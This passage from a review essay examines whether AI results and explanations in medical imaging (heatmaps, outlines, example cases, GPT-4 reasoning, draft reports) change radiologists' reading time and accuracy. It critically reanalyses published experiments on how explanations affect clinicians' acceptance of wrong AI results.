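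Wenderott and colleagues also combined three studies of turnaround for flagged head CTs. All three hospitals or hospital groups used software from the same company, Aidoc. Average turnaround fell by 11 minutes in one study and rose by 3 and 13 minutes in the other two. The differences must have come from the hospitals, the way they used the software, or other changes over time.

### What the reviews found

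Wenderott and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of AI in routine medical imaging, found in searches that ended in May 2023. Of the 33 studies that measured time, 22 (67%) reported a reduction, which was statistically significant in 13. But when the researchers combined 12 of the more comparable studies in three meta-analyses, none showed a significant effect.

The 67% figure looks more favorable partly because it covers very different tasks. In some studies, the software outlined organs for radiotherapy and a clinician corrected the outlines, which saves manual drawing but is a different job from checking a diagnosis. Of the 11 studies that the review lists under reading time, seven reported a decrease (four significant) and four reported an increase (two significant). Even these 11 don't all measure the same thing, since one "reading time" averaged 85 minutes per CT and must include waiting.

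The meta-analyses don't rule out an effect of AI on reading time. Two of the three concerned radiology, and the third concerned colonoscopy. The one on CT reading combined four studies and estimated that AI shortened reading by 0.60 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.02 shorter to 0.82 longer. That range includes both a large reduction and a large increase in reading time.

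Most of the underlying studies were weak. Wenderott and colleagues rated the risk of bias as serious or critical in 40 of the 45 non-randomised studies and as high in all three randomised ones. More than half of the 48 studies had declared or potential conflicts of interest, and none measured cognitive load.

Three older studies in the review come closest to timing the check, because the radiologists read each case first and then looked at the AI results. The second step added 23 seconds to a mammogram reading of about two minutes in a 2010 study, 22 seconds to a chest CT reading of 75 seconds in a 2012 study, and 33 seconds to a lung CT reading of about five minutes in a 2019 study. The software in the first two is much older than today's, and the added time includes viewing results that needed no real checking. Still, these figures suggest that a second look can add from a tenth to almost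 a third to the reading time.

Newer reviews haven't resolved the question. In their 2025 review of what helps and hinders AI in routine imaging, Wenderott and colleagues found that 22 of 31 studies reported better efficiency, 2 worse efficiency and 7 no change. This is again a count of studies, so a trivial improvement counts as much as a large one. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Chen and colleagues in which AI shortened reading time by 27%, but add that experiments may not capture how radiologists use AI in practice.

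Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, reviewed 21 studies, six of which reported on efficiency. They conclude that efficiency gains were concentrated in normal scans. This conclusion is based on one study, the chest X-ray study by Shin and colleagues, and the screening centres had the opposite result.

Some reported time savings don't come from radiologists reading faster. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026) reports that AI interpreted head CTs about 59 minutes sooner than radiologists did. This figure compares the software's speed with the radiologists' and doesn't measure how long a radiologist takes when she has to check the software's result.

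### Why hospital data can't isolate missing reasons

None of these studies compared the same AI tool with and without reasons for its results. When a hospital introduces a tool, its radiologists get unexplained results, false alerts and extra clicks all at once. Staff, patients and workload may also change in the same months.

When a radiologist spends an extra minute on a false alert, timestamps can't show whether she was wondering why the software flagged the scan, examining a calcium deposit she would have examined anyway, or waiting for the AI image to load. Comparing false alerts with correct ones wouldn't separate these causes, because correct alerts can also be unexplained.

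Shin and colleagues hid the results in some months, which avoids part of the problem because the software stays the same and the researchers know which scans it flagged. But when the results are visible again, radiologists face the software's errors and the extra display as well as the missing reasons, and any of these could affect reading times. Comparisons between hospitals have a similar weakness. The pulmonary embolism tool showed a heatmap and had a much higher share of correct flags than the head CT tool, so either difference could explain a gap in checking time between them.

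A hospital could test whether explanations change reading times by showing AI results throughout the study and randomly choosing, for each flagged scan, whether the radiologist sees only the flag or also a reason for it. Both groups of scans would then have the same software, rate of false alerts and months of the year. The researchers would also need to measure accuracy.

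## Experiments with heatmaps, outlines and similar cases

In *The Clinical Value of Explainable Deep Learning for Diagnosing Fungal Keratitis*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2021) timed eye doctors as they read images without AI, with an unexplained AI result, and with the same result plus a heatmap. Inexperienced doctors were slower with unexplained AI than without AI, and heatmaps reduced the delay. In a similar experiment, radiologists were more accurate with heatmaps than with an AI score alone, but they weren't clearly faster and didn't catch more of the AI's mistakes.

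### Looking for fungus in the cornea

Fungal keratitis is a corneal infection that can cause blindness. The fungus grows in thin threads called hyphae, which doctors can look for with a microscope that images the living eye. Xu and colleagues used 1,089 of these microscope images from 35 eyes, 17 with a fungal infection and 18 with a bacterial one.

The nine ophthalmologists were three experts, three doctors with more than five years of experience, and three novices in their third year of specialist training. Each doctor read every image once, with a third of the images in each condition. They always saw the original image first. In the two AI conditions, they then clicked to open a bar chart of the AI's probabilities that hyphae were present or absent. One of these conditions also showed two heatmaps. The researchers recorded reading times without telling the doctors.

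Novices took longer per image with the bare probabilities than without AI (p = 0.040), and less time with the heatmaps than with the bare probabilities (p = 0.045). Even with the heatmaps they tended to be slower than without AI, but not significantly (p = 0.092). The more experienced doctors showed the same pattern, but none of the differences were significant. Xu and colleagues present the average times only in a chart and don't state how many seconds the heatmaps saved.

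This evidence is thin because it comes from three novices and the p-values are only just below 0.05. Xu and colleagues set their threshold at 0.05 divided by the number of tests, which is about 0.017 for three comparisons. The novices' p-values are above that threshold unless they already include the correction, which is unclear from the paper.

The heatmaps had little effect on accuracy. Novices were right on 80.7% of images without AI, 89.0% with only the AI's probabilities and 90.7% with heatmaps. Experts were right on about 97% in all three conditions, roughly the same as the AI alone.

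If the heatmap did save time, it may have done so by showing doctors where to look rather than by explaining the AI's result. Hyphae are visible threads, so a doctor can check for herself whether a marked area contains them. A plain circle might have saved as much time, but the experiment didn't test one. Xu and colleagues also suggest that when the AI wrongly reported hyphae, the heatmap highlighted meaningless areas, which helped doctors notice the mistake. They don't report separate times for those images.

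### How software computes a heatmap

Siegel's method of blanking out parts of the image, described earlier, has to run the model again for every region. Xu and colleagues used a quicker method called Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which works on numbers inside the neural network:

1. The network passes the image through a series of layers. The last of its image-processing layers produces a stack of small grids called *feature maps*. Each one has high numbers wherever a certain pattern appears, such as a thin bright line.
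2. For each feature map, the software calculates how much the score for "hyphae present" would change if the numbers in the map rose slightly. The average of these changes is the map's weight.
3. The software multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds the results together.
4. It replaces negative totals with zero, enlarges the grid to the size of the image and colours it.

In symbols,

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right),$$

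where $y$ is the score, $A^k_{ij}$ is the number at position $(i, j)$ in feature map $k$, $Z$ is the number of positions and $\alpha_k$ is the weight. ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and $L$ is the heatmap.

Suppose a network had only two feature maps, one for threads with a weight of 0.5 and one for round cells with a weight of −0.4. At a spot where the maps have the values 6 and 2, the total is $0.5 \times 6 - 0.4 \times 2 = 2.2$, so the spot gets a colour. At another spot, with the values 1 and 5, the total is −1.5. The software sets this total to zero, so the spot stays blank like an empty part of the image, even though the round cells there lowered the score.

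A Grad-CAM heatmap therefore shows only the evidence for a result, not the evidence against it.

The heatmap is also blurry. The standard version of the network that Xu and colleagues used shrinks an image of 384 by 384 pixels to a 12 by 12 grid, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. To bring out single threads, they added a second heatmap, *guided Grad-CAM*, which combines Grad-CAM with a finer map of individual pixels.

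### A bare score against a score with a heatmap

Two experiments with chest X-rays resemble the eye study, but each lacks part of its design. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) timed radiologists with and without heatmaps but tested nobody without AI. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) included readings without AI but didn't measure time.

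In early 2024, Senoner and colleagues ran an online experiment in which 113 US radiologists each looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to see either an AI score alone or the score with a heatmap for all 50 X-rays. The score ran from 0 to 100, and the radiologists were told that a score below 90 meant the AI suspected a lesion. The researchers also ran the experiment with 48 workers at a Siemens factory, who looked for defects in images of circuit boards.

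| | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Correct AI results accepted | 72.4% | 82.1% | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong AI results rejected | 57.7% | 50.8% | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Time per image | 10.71 s | 10.29 s | 5.01 s | 4.88 s |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of X-rays with a lesion and the share of X-rays without one that a radiologist classified correctly. Radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions whether or not they had heatmaps, so the whole 4.7-percentage-point improvement in balanced accuracy came from fewer false positives. The published averages imply that a typical radiologist wrongly reported a lesion on about 14 of the 43 lesion-free X-rays when she had only the score, and on about 10 when she also had heatmaps.

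This could mean that the heatmaps helped radiologists check the AI, or only that they made the AI more persuasive. The AI was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays, so radiologists would have become more accurate just by agreeing with it more often. If they had been checking better, they should also have rejected more of its wrong results. The factory workers did, but the radiologists rejected slightly fewer. That drop may be due to chance, since it concerns only five X-rays and Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for it. They attribute the gains in both experiments to people following the AI more when it was right and overruling it more when it was wrong, but the radiologists did only the first.

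The AI's answers were easier to check in the factory task. A worker who looks at the highlighted part of a circuit board can see that a component is missing, while a radiologist who looks at a highlighted shadow may still not know whether it is a lesion or two overlapping vessels. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help only when they let people check the answer. The factory AI was also more accurate, which may have contributed to the difference in results.

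The radiologists' times differed by 0.42 seconds, which was not significant. The published t-value implies a standard error of about 1.1 seconds, so the data are compatible with heatmaps saving about 2.5 seconds per X-ray or adding about 1.7. Either would be a large change to a ten-second reading. The heatmaps may also have shortened the check without shortening the reading, because looking at a heatmap takes time. Because every radiologist had AI, the experiment can't show how much of the ten seconds they spent on the AI result.

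### Outlines around the finding

An outline is simpler than a heatmap and isn't meant to show how the model works. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 222 physicians a written diagnosis with each chest X-ray. Sometimes an annotation on the image showed where the condition was visible. Some physicians thought the advice came from an AI, and others thought it came from a radiologist.

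The annotations improved accuracy by 5.7% among physicians in internal and emergency medicine, which was just significant (p = 0.042). Radiologists improved by 3.4%, which was not significant (p = 0.120), although the annotation seemed to help them considerably on the hardest case. These results come from six cases, because the researchers had to leave out one normal X-ray and another that had appeared without its annotation.

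All the advice in Gaube and colleagues' experiment was correct, so a physician who accepted it without looking at the X-ray would have had a perfect score. The experiment therefore can't show whether annotations help physicians recognise a mistake. It measured physicians' accuracy, confidence and opinions of the advice, but not how long they took.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) deliberately included wrong results in their study, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. The main analysis covers five radiologists, who read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT. Half the patients had lung cancer. The researchers made up the AI results, which were either "normal" or "abnormal", and 12 of them were wrong. In the last session, a box surrounded the suspicious area whenever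 the result was "abnormal".

| Share of wrong decisions | No AI | Result only | Result with box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cancers that the AI called normal | 2.7% | 33.0% | 20.7% |
| 8 clear X-rays that the AI called abnormal | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results misled the radiologists badly with or without boxes. The boxes seemed to help with the missed cancers (p = 0.04), but the improvement on the clear X-rays was not significant.

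The result for the missed cancers is puzzling because the AI put no box on X-rays it called normal, so the boxes can't have directly helped radiologists check those four X-rays. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on the other X-rays saved effort, which the radiologists could use to search the unmarked ones. That would be a benefit, but they didn't measure time or effort. The session with boxes also always came last, after the radiologists had read the same X-rays three times. The drop from 33.0% to 20.7% amounts to two or three decisions out of 20, since five radiologists each read the four X-rays.

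The table shows sessions in which the radiologists believed that the AI result would stay in the patient's file. In another session without boxes, the researchers told them that the result would be deleted. The radiologists then wrongly recommended a CT for 80.5% of the clear X-rays that the AI labeled abnormal, compared with 86.0% in the session without boxes shown in the table (p = 0.03). The AI results came without explanations in both sessions, so opacity can't account for the difference.

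### Finding similar cases

Software can also show the radiologist images from other patients, chosen by diagnosis or by appearance. Choosing by diagnosis is easy. If the AI reports a pneumothorax, the software fetches a few X-rays on which doctors have confirmed one.

To find cases that look similar, a neural network turns every stored image into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Training gives similar embeddings to images that the network treats as alike. The software then computes a new scan's embedding, measures its distance to all the stored ones and shows the closest cases with their known diagnoses.

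Suppose software finds the five cases most similar to a lung nodule, and three are proven cancers and two are harmless scars. The radiologist has five more images to look at, but she can compare her patient with both kinds and see that appearance alone doesn't show whether the nodule is cancer. If the software had searched by diagnosis after the AI reported cancer, she would have seen five cancers. However, the network may treat two scans as similar because they came from the same scanner or because the patients were lying in the same position.

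An experiment with 220 US physicians, run between April and September 2022, compared two ways of explaining AI advice. The group included 132 radiologists, and most of the 220 were still in training. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right on six and wrong on two. Some saw a box around the region that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw a typical X-ray of the proposed diagnosis from another patient. They examined each X-ray before opening the advice, so the researchers could measure separately how long they spent on the advice.

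| Advice | Shown with it | Physicians' accuracy | Time spent on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Box | 92.8% | 19.0 s |
| Correct | Example X-ray | 85.3% | 22.7 s |
| Wrong | Box | 23.6% | 19.6 s |
| Wrong | Example X-ray | 26.1% | 23.5 s |

The boxes saved almost 4 seconds per X-ray. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw boxes were also more accurate. When the advice was wrong, about three in four final diagnoses were wrong with either aid, and the small difference between the aids was not significant.

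Most worryingly, the physicians spent less than a second longer on wrong advice than on correct advice, although someone who notices that advice doesn't fit the image should need more time. Those who saw boxes also agreed with the advice more quickly than those who saw examples, whether it was right or wrong. Some of the 4 seconds they saved may therefore have come from skipping checks. Everyone saw either a box or an example, so the experiment can't show whether either makes a result quicker to check than no explanation does.

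### Asking readers to compare

Solomon and colleagues designed their method, *2-factor retrieval*, to make readers verify the AI's answer. The software shows the AI's diagnosis next to four X-rays on which physicians have confirmed the same diagnosis. The reader recalls what the condition looks like and compares the examples with her patient's X-ray. If they don't match, she has a reason to doubt the AI.

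In the experiment, 69 physicians, including 25 radiologists, each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays from a list of 14 options. They diagnosed three X-rays under each of four conditions: without AI, with the AI's diagnosis alone, with the diagnosis and an optional heatmap, and with the diagnosis and four examples. The researchers chose the X-rays so that the AI was right on two thirds of them. The last column of the table combines the two published figures in that proportion.

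| Shown to the physician | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | All X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |
| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and heatmap | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and four examples | 69% | 27% | 55% |

Solomon and colleagues say that examples gave the highest overall accuracy, at 70%, but that figure covers only the X-rays the AI got right. Over all X-rays, examples raised accuracy by about three percentage points compared with the diagnosis alone. The margin of error on each figure is at least 12 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

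The differences look larger among radiologists. When the AI was right, radiologists were right on about 65% of X-rays with examples, 60% with the diagnosis alone and 50% with the heatmap. The ten-point gap between the diagnosis alone and the heatmap is weak evidence that heatmaps confuse experts, because it amounts to only about five answers: 25 radiologists read about two such X-rays each per condition, or roughly 50 readings.

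The examples didn't help when the AI was wrong, which is when comparing should matter most. One reason may be that these X-rays were hard, since physicians got only 24% of them right without AI. Another may be the scoring. A physician who saw that her patient's X-ray looked nothing like the four examples, and correctly rejected the AI's diagnosis, would still be marked wrong if she then chose incorrectly from the 13 remaining options.

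Looking at four extra X-rays must take some time. Without a measurement, we can't tell whether the comparison replaces a longer check or is done in addition to it.

### A claimed saving of 25%

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest time saving from heatmaps. Three radiologists assessed 912 lung CT images, first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them. Reading time fell by about 25%, and accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%.

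As in the mammography experiment, practice alone could explain this, because the radiologists always read without heatmaps first. They may also have remembered the images, and Nady and colleagues don't mention a break between the readings. The researchers don't report how they measured time or how many seconds a reading took.

Memory could have helped more than usual here, because the 912 images probably came from only 24 patients. The study's test set also has 912 images, and they come from 24 patients, or 38 images per patient. In the study's labelled data, every image from a patient with cancer counted as a cancer image, so a radiologist who recognised a patient could reuse an earlier answer without looking for the tumour again.

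It's also unclear whether the radiologists saw the AI's prediction during the first reading. If they saw it only in the second, the time saving may have come from the prediction rather than the heatmap. The model classified about 99% of the test images correctly, so following it would have brought the radiologists close to their final accuracy. In the aneurysm and mammography experiments, readers were 20 to 25% faster with AI, which is about the same saving as here.

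### Testing the heatmap itself

A heatmap can be wrong even when the AI's result is right. Nady and colleagues compared their heatmaps with tumour outlines drawn by radiologists. They divided the area of overlap by the total area the two covered together, so a perfect match would score 1. The average was 0.72. In another test, the brightest point of the heatmap fell inside the tumour 91% of the time.

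They also report that the heatmap missed a tumour or highlighted it too weakly in only three to five images. This is hard to reconcile with the 91%. If half of the 912 images showed a tumour, the brightest point would have been outside the tumour in about 40 of them.

A heatmap that matches the outlines well is useful for finding tumours, but it doesn't necessarily show what the model relied on. For Siegel's models that relied on a cancer clinic's label, an accurate heatmap would score 0 for overlap with the tumour. A misleading one that highlighted the tumour would score high, and the radiologist would have no reason to be suspicious.

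Senoner and colleagues checked their chest X-ray heatmaps by producing new ones with two other methods, and the results were similar. This makes it less likely that the highlighted regions were an artifact of one method. But several methods can share a weakness, so their agreement doesn't prove that the model used those regions.

More direct tests alter the model or the image. Researchers can cover the highlighted region and see whether the prediction changes, or scramble the numbers that the network learned in training. Scrambling erases what the network learned about disease, so a heatmap that reflects how the model makes its predictions should change completely. Guided backpropagation, the technique behind the finer maps in the eye study, does badly on the scrambling test. Its maps keep tracing the edges in the image even after much of the network has been scrambled, so a sharp picture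 of a thread is weak evidence that the model detected a thread.

An inaccurate heatmap matters little when the radiologist can confirm the finding on the images herself. But she needs the heatmap to be accurate when she treats it as evidence, for instance when she accepts a cancer diagnosis partly because the heatmap highlights a plausible area.

The colours can also mislead the radiologist. Software usually scales them so that the strongest region in each image is bright red, so a region that barely affected the score on one scan can look as alarming as a decisive region on another. When the AI wrongly reports a lesion, the brightest area may well fall on whatever looks most like one, which makes the mistake more convincing. When the AI misses a lesion, a map of the evidence for disease may show nothing there, so it doesn't help her with the error she most needs to catch.

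Suppose the AI flags a chest CT and the heatmap is brightest over a rib, 3 cm from the nearest nodule. The AI may have mistaken the rib for a nodule. It may have detected the real nodule while the heatmap highlighted the wrong place. Or it may have responded to something near the rib that the radiologist hasn't noticed. She still has to search the lungs, as she would with a flag alone, but she also has to examine the rib and decide how much to trust the heatmap.

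## Experiments with written explanations and draft reports

A written explanation can give reasons that a heatmap can't, such as that the software flagged pneumonia because a shadow has hazy edges. In a large experiment, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning made more correct diagnoses than those who saw a short answer, but they accepted the AI's mistakes just as often. In another experiment, written explanations added about 7 seconds to the reading of each chest X-ray and made doctors more likely to accept a wrong result. Draft reports may save more time, probably because the radiologist has less to write, but she then has to check a page of statements.

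### Step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested advice from GPT-4, a large language model (software that generates text) that also accepts images. In late 2025, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from the Image Challenge, a series of diagnostic puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For each patient they saw a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images, and they typed a diagnosis in their own words. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups:

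- 24 worked without AI.
- 24 saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation.
- 30 saw five possible diagnoses, ranked by likelihood, with a short justification for each.
- 23 saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists given the AI's step-by-step reasoning were more accurate than those without AI by 12.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also more accurate than those given the single diagnosis, by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2), and those given the ranked list, by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3). Neither the single diagnosis nor the ranked list significantly improved accuracy compared with no AI.

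GPT-4's output in the single-diagnosis group averaged 63 words, longer than the patient descriptions, and often repeated a few findings in support of the diagnosis, so the result wasn't quite opaque. The experiment compared a short explanation with a long one.

The reasoning was also unusually easy to check. One patient was a 59-year-old woman with a painful eye that had been blind for years. The description stated that scans had shown a mass behind the eye and many masses in the liver. GPT-4 went through these facts and correctly concluded that she had a melanoma of the eye that had spread. A radiologist could check most of the steps against the description, without searching a scan. One step was headed "Pathological Confirmation", although the description said only that surgeons had removed the eye to obtain tissue and gave no laboratory result.

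The article doesn't report how long each group took. The reasoning averaged 189 words, three times as long as the single-diagnosis output, so at 240 words a minute it would take about half a minute longer to read. That is a lot of extra time for a chest X-ray but not for a difficult puzzle. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for decision time and for the length of the advice and of the answers, the advantage of reasoning over no AI shrank from 12.2 to 4.6 points but remained significant. The adjusted result is hard to interpret because, if reasoning helps by making radiologists think for longer, adjusting for time removes part of the benefit.

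### Did the reasoning expose GPT-4's mistakes?

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors. If so, radiologists who saw the reasoning should have accepted fewer wrong diagnoses. The table shows how often each group gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, counting only the top diagnosis for the ranked list.

| GPT-4's output | Single diagnosis | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
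|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right, explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis about 30% of the time, whether they saw the reasoning or only a single diagnosis. The extra 126 words of reasoning didn't help them notice the mistake. Errors in the reasoning didn't put them off a correct diagnosis either, since they accepted 94.0% of correct diagnoses with a wrong explanation and 90.8% of those with a right one. If they were using the reasoning to check the diagnosis, wrong reasoning should have made them more suspicious.

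GPT-4 itself was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step. It got 16 of the 20 cases right (80%), compared with 15 (75%) when it gave a single diagnosis and 13 (65%) when it gave a ranked list and only the top diagnosis counted. A radiologist who copied GPT-4 every time would therefore have scored 5 percentage points higher with the reasoning than with the single diagnosis.

Based on counts reconstructed from the published percentages, the whole 7.2-point advantage came from cases that GPT-4 got right. Radiologists gave GPT-4's correct diagnosis in about 340 of 460 answers (73.9%) with reasoning and about 320 of 480 (66.7%) with the single diagnosis. About 4.4 points of the difference came from the extra case GPT-4 got right with reasoning, and the other 2.8 came from radiologists accepting correct diagnoses slightly more often, 92% of the time instead of 89%.

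The researchers' own adjusted analysis is more favourable to reasoning. After they controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.7 times as high with reasoning as with the single diagnosis (P = 0.016), and about 2.8 times as high as with the ranked list. This suggests that the greater accuracy of GPT-4's reasoned answers doesn't fully explain the benefit. But the benefit could still come from radiologists being more willing to accept correct diagnoses, rather than from their catching more errors.

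Spitzer and colleagues also separately analyzed the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in all three formats, apparently eight of the 20. Radiologists diagnosed 94.0% of these correctly when shown GPT-4's reasoning, 95.8% with the ranked list, 89.6% with the single diagnosis and 77.6% without AI. Reasoning no longer had a significant advantage over the other formats. They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the format mattered most, and eight cases are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

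The clearest result is that the ranked list misled radiologists, who accepted its top diagnosis 80.0% of the time when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. For the woman with the painful eye, GPT-4 put a metastatic carcinoma first and left melanoma off the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five makes people feel the answer must be on it. GPT-4 also made different mistakes in different formats, so the wrong answers at the top of the list may have been more plausible than those in other formats.

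When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists in the experiment rejected its short answers as often as its reasoned ones. This doesn't support the warning in *Medical diagnoses*, an article from LMU, the Munich university where several of the researchers work, that short answers can create misplaced confidence. The article also warns about unelaborated lists. The experiment's lists were misleading, but they were detailed, averaging 209 words, more than the step-by-step reasoning.

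The experiment used a version of GPT-4 from February 2024. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so any single explanation is more likely to be right, but radiologists may also get less practice at noticing a wrong one.

### Right about the shadow, wrong about the disease

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, measured both accuracy and time. Their 85 participants were mostly doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays and judged whether a finding the AI suggested, such as pneumonia, was definitely present, maybe present or absent. The AI was right on 70% of the X-rays.

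Everyone read 20 X-rays under each of four conditions: with no explanation, with a heatmap, with a written explanation and with both. The written explanations resembled sentences from a radiology report and covered details such as the location and size of a finding. Three experienced radiologists rated how much of each explanation was factually correct.

| Shown with the AI's suggestion | Time per X-ray | Added time |
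|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 36.0 s | – |
| Heatmap | 39.6 s | 3.6 s |
| Written explanation | 42.8 s | 6.8 s |
| Written explanation and heatmap | 43.1 s | 7.1 s |

Averaged over all the X-rays, no kind of explanation made a significant difference to accuracy. A written explanation on each of 100 X-rays would therefore add about 11 minutes without a significant gain in overall accuracy. Some of that time may be due to the experiment itself, because the researchers tried to make participants engage with each explanation by asking how useful it was.

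When the AI was wrong, participants were about 6 percentage points less accurate with only a written explanation than with a heatmap, and about 7 points less accurate than with both. Overall, participants with only a written explanation also agreed with the AI slightly more often, 67.3% of the time compared with an average of 63.8% under the other conditions.

Explanations were most misleading when they were largely correct but accompanied a wrong result. Suppose the AI reports pneumonia and cites a hazy area at the base of the right lung. The hazy area is there, but it is a partly collapsed piece of lung. A doctor who checks the explanation will find the hazy area and may stop looking. When the AI was wrong and the explanation relatively accurate, participants were about 10 percentage points more likely to accept the result with a written explanation than with none. As in Fok and Weld's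 problem of the three exits, a true reason for one diagnosis doesn't rule out the others.

When the AI was right but its explanation was relatively poor, however, participants did better with written explanations than with heatmaps, apparently because they agreed with the AI despite the errors in the text. As in the GPT-4 experiment, these errors did little to make readers suspicious.

Text and heatmap together worked best when a right result came with a good explanation or a wrong result came with a poor one. In those cases, accuracy was about 6 points higher than with no explanation. The heatmap may have helped by showing readers where on the image they could check the text. But software can't show the combination only in those cases, because that would require knowing in advance which results are wrong.

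Participants spent no more time on explanations that contained errors than on accurate ones. In the earlier experiment, the physicians who saw boxes and example X-rays also spent almost the same time on right and wrong advice. Participants in the later experiment still liked the written explanations best. On average, they thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the same model produced both. A hospital that chose the kind of explanation its doctors preferred could end up with the most misleading kind.

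### Persuasive reasons and expert readers

In a study published in August 2026, Taehee Lee and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital tested whether specialists are harder to persuade with a bad reason, using ten readers and 100 chest imaging cases. According to *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, an account of the study by the company RT Medical, the readers diagnosed each case without AI and then again with multiple-choice suggestions and written reasons. The suggestions came from one of two systems, one right on 76% of cases and the other on 27%.

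Better-written explanations made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). At that second ratio, a reader who would otherwise accept 30% of wrong suggestions would accept about 42%. Expertise reduced the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by almost half, so explanations may be safest for expert radiologists, who need them least.

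RT Medical advises radiologists to write down their own diagnosis before they look at the AI's. The study found that readers who were confident in their own diagnosis accepted fewer wrong suggestions, but every reader made a diagnosis first, so the study can't show that doing so protected them. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, forming an opinion first made no noticeable difference.

It's also unclear how much of the higher accuracy came from the model itself. RT Medical attributes the two accuracy figures to different models, GPT-5 and GPT-4o. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, a news report on the study, says that experts' written descriptions of the images raised accuracy from 27% to 76%. The model and the descriptions may both have contributed. If the descriptions made most of the difference, an expert had to study the images before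 the software could produce a good explanation, and any estimate of the time an explanation takes should include the expert's time.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* describes another study, in which readers of 40 brain MRI scans wrote down their findings and three likely diagnoses, then revised the diagnoses after GPT-4.1 made suggestions based on what they wrote. The quality of the suggestions depended heavily on the quality of the descriptions. With descriptions by neuroradiologists, GPT-4.1 and two other language models were right 79 to 84% of the time.

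Suggestions like these take little effort to check, because the reader already knows every finding they are based on. But the software in this study worked only from the text, so it couldn't point out a lesion that the reader had overlooked.

### Checking a draft report

When software circles a nodule, the radiologist has one claim to check. A draft report for the same chest CT might contain 20 statements, and she takes responsibility for all of them when she signs it. If each statement has a 98% chance of being right and the errors are independent, $0.98^{20} \approx 67\%$ of drafts will be free of errors, so she would have to correct about one draft in three.

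Some statements in a draft report take much longer to check than others. A radiologist can check "A 6 mm nodule in the right lower lobe" by looking at a single spot. To check "No pulmonary embolism", she has to follow the lung arteries branch by branch, as she would without a draft. Most statements in a typical report describe normal findings, and these are the slowest to check and the easiest to accept.

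Omissions are even harder to catch. If the draft leaves out a second nodule, the radiologist can correct every sentence and still miss it unless she searches the lungs herself.

However, a draft can replace some of the writing, which a flag can't. A radiologist who normally spends two minutes dictating might spend half a minute editing, so her total time could fall even if she spends longer checking the AI than she would with a flag. A study that measures only total time can't distinguish time saved on writing from time saved by skipping checks.

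### NVIDIA's tests with two radiologists

A team led by the chip company NVIDIA compared a plain list of abnormalities with full reasoning (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*). Two radiologists with at least ten years of practice interpreted ten chest X-rays, eight of them abnormal. They read each one without AI and dictated a report, then saw it again with the AI's list, and finally with written reasoning and a draft report that they could copy and edit.

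For the abnormal X-rays, reading and reporting took about 5.5 minutes without AI and 2.5 minutes with the reasoning and draft. For the normal ones, the times were nearly the same. The radiologists mostly disagreed that the list alone saved them writing time, explaining that when it gave a label such as "pneumothorax", they still had to go back to the X-ray to locate and describe the finding.

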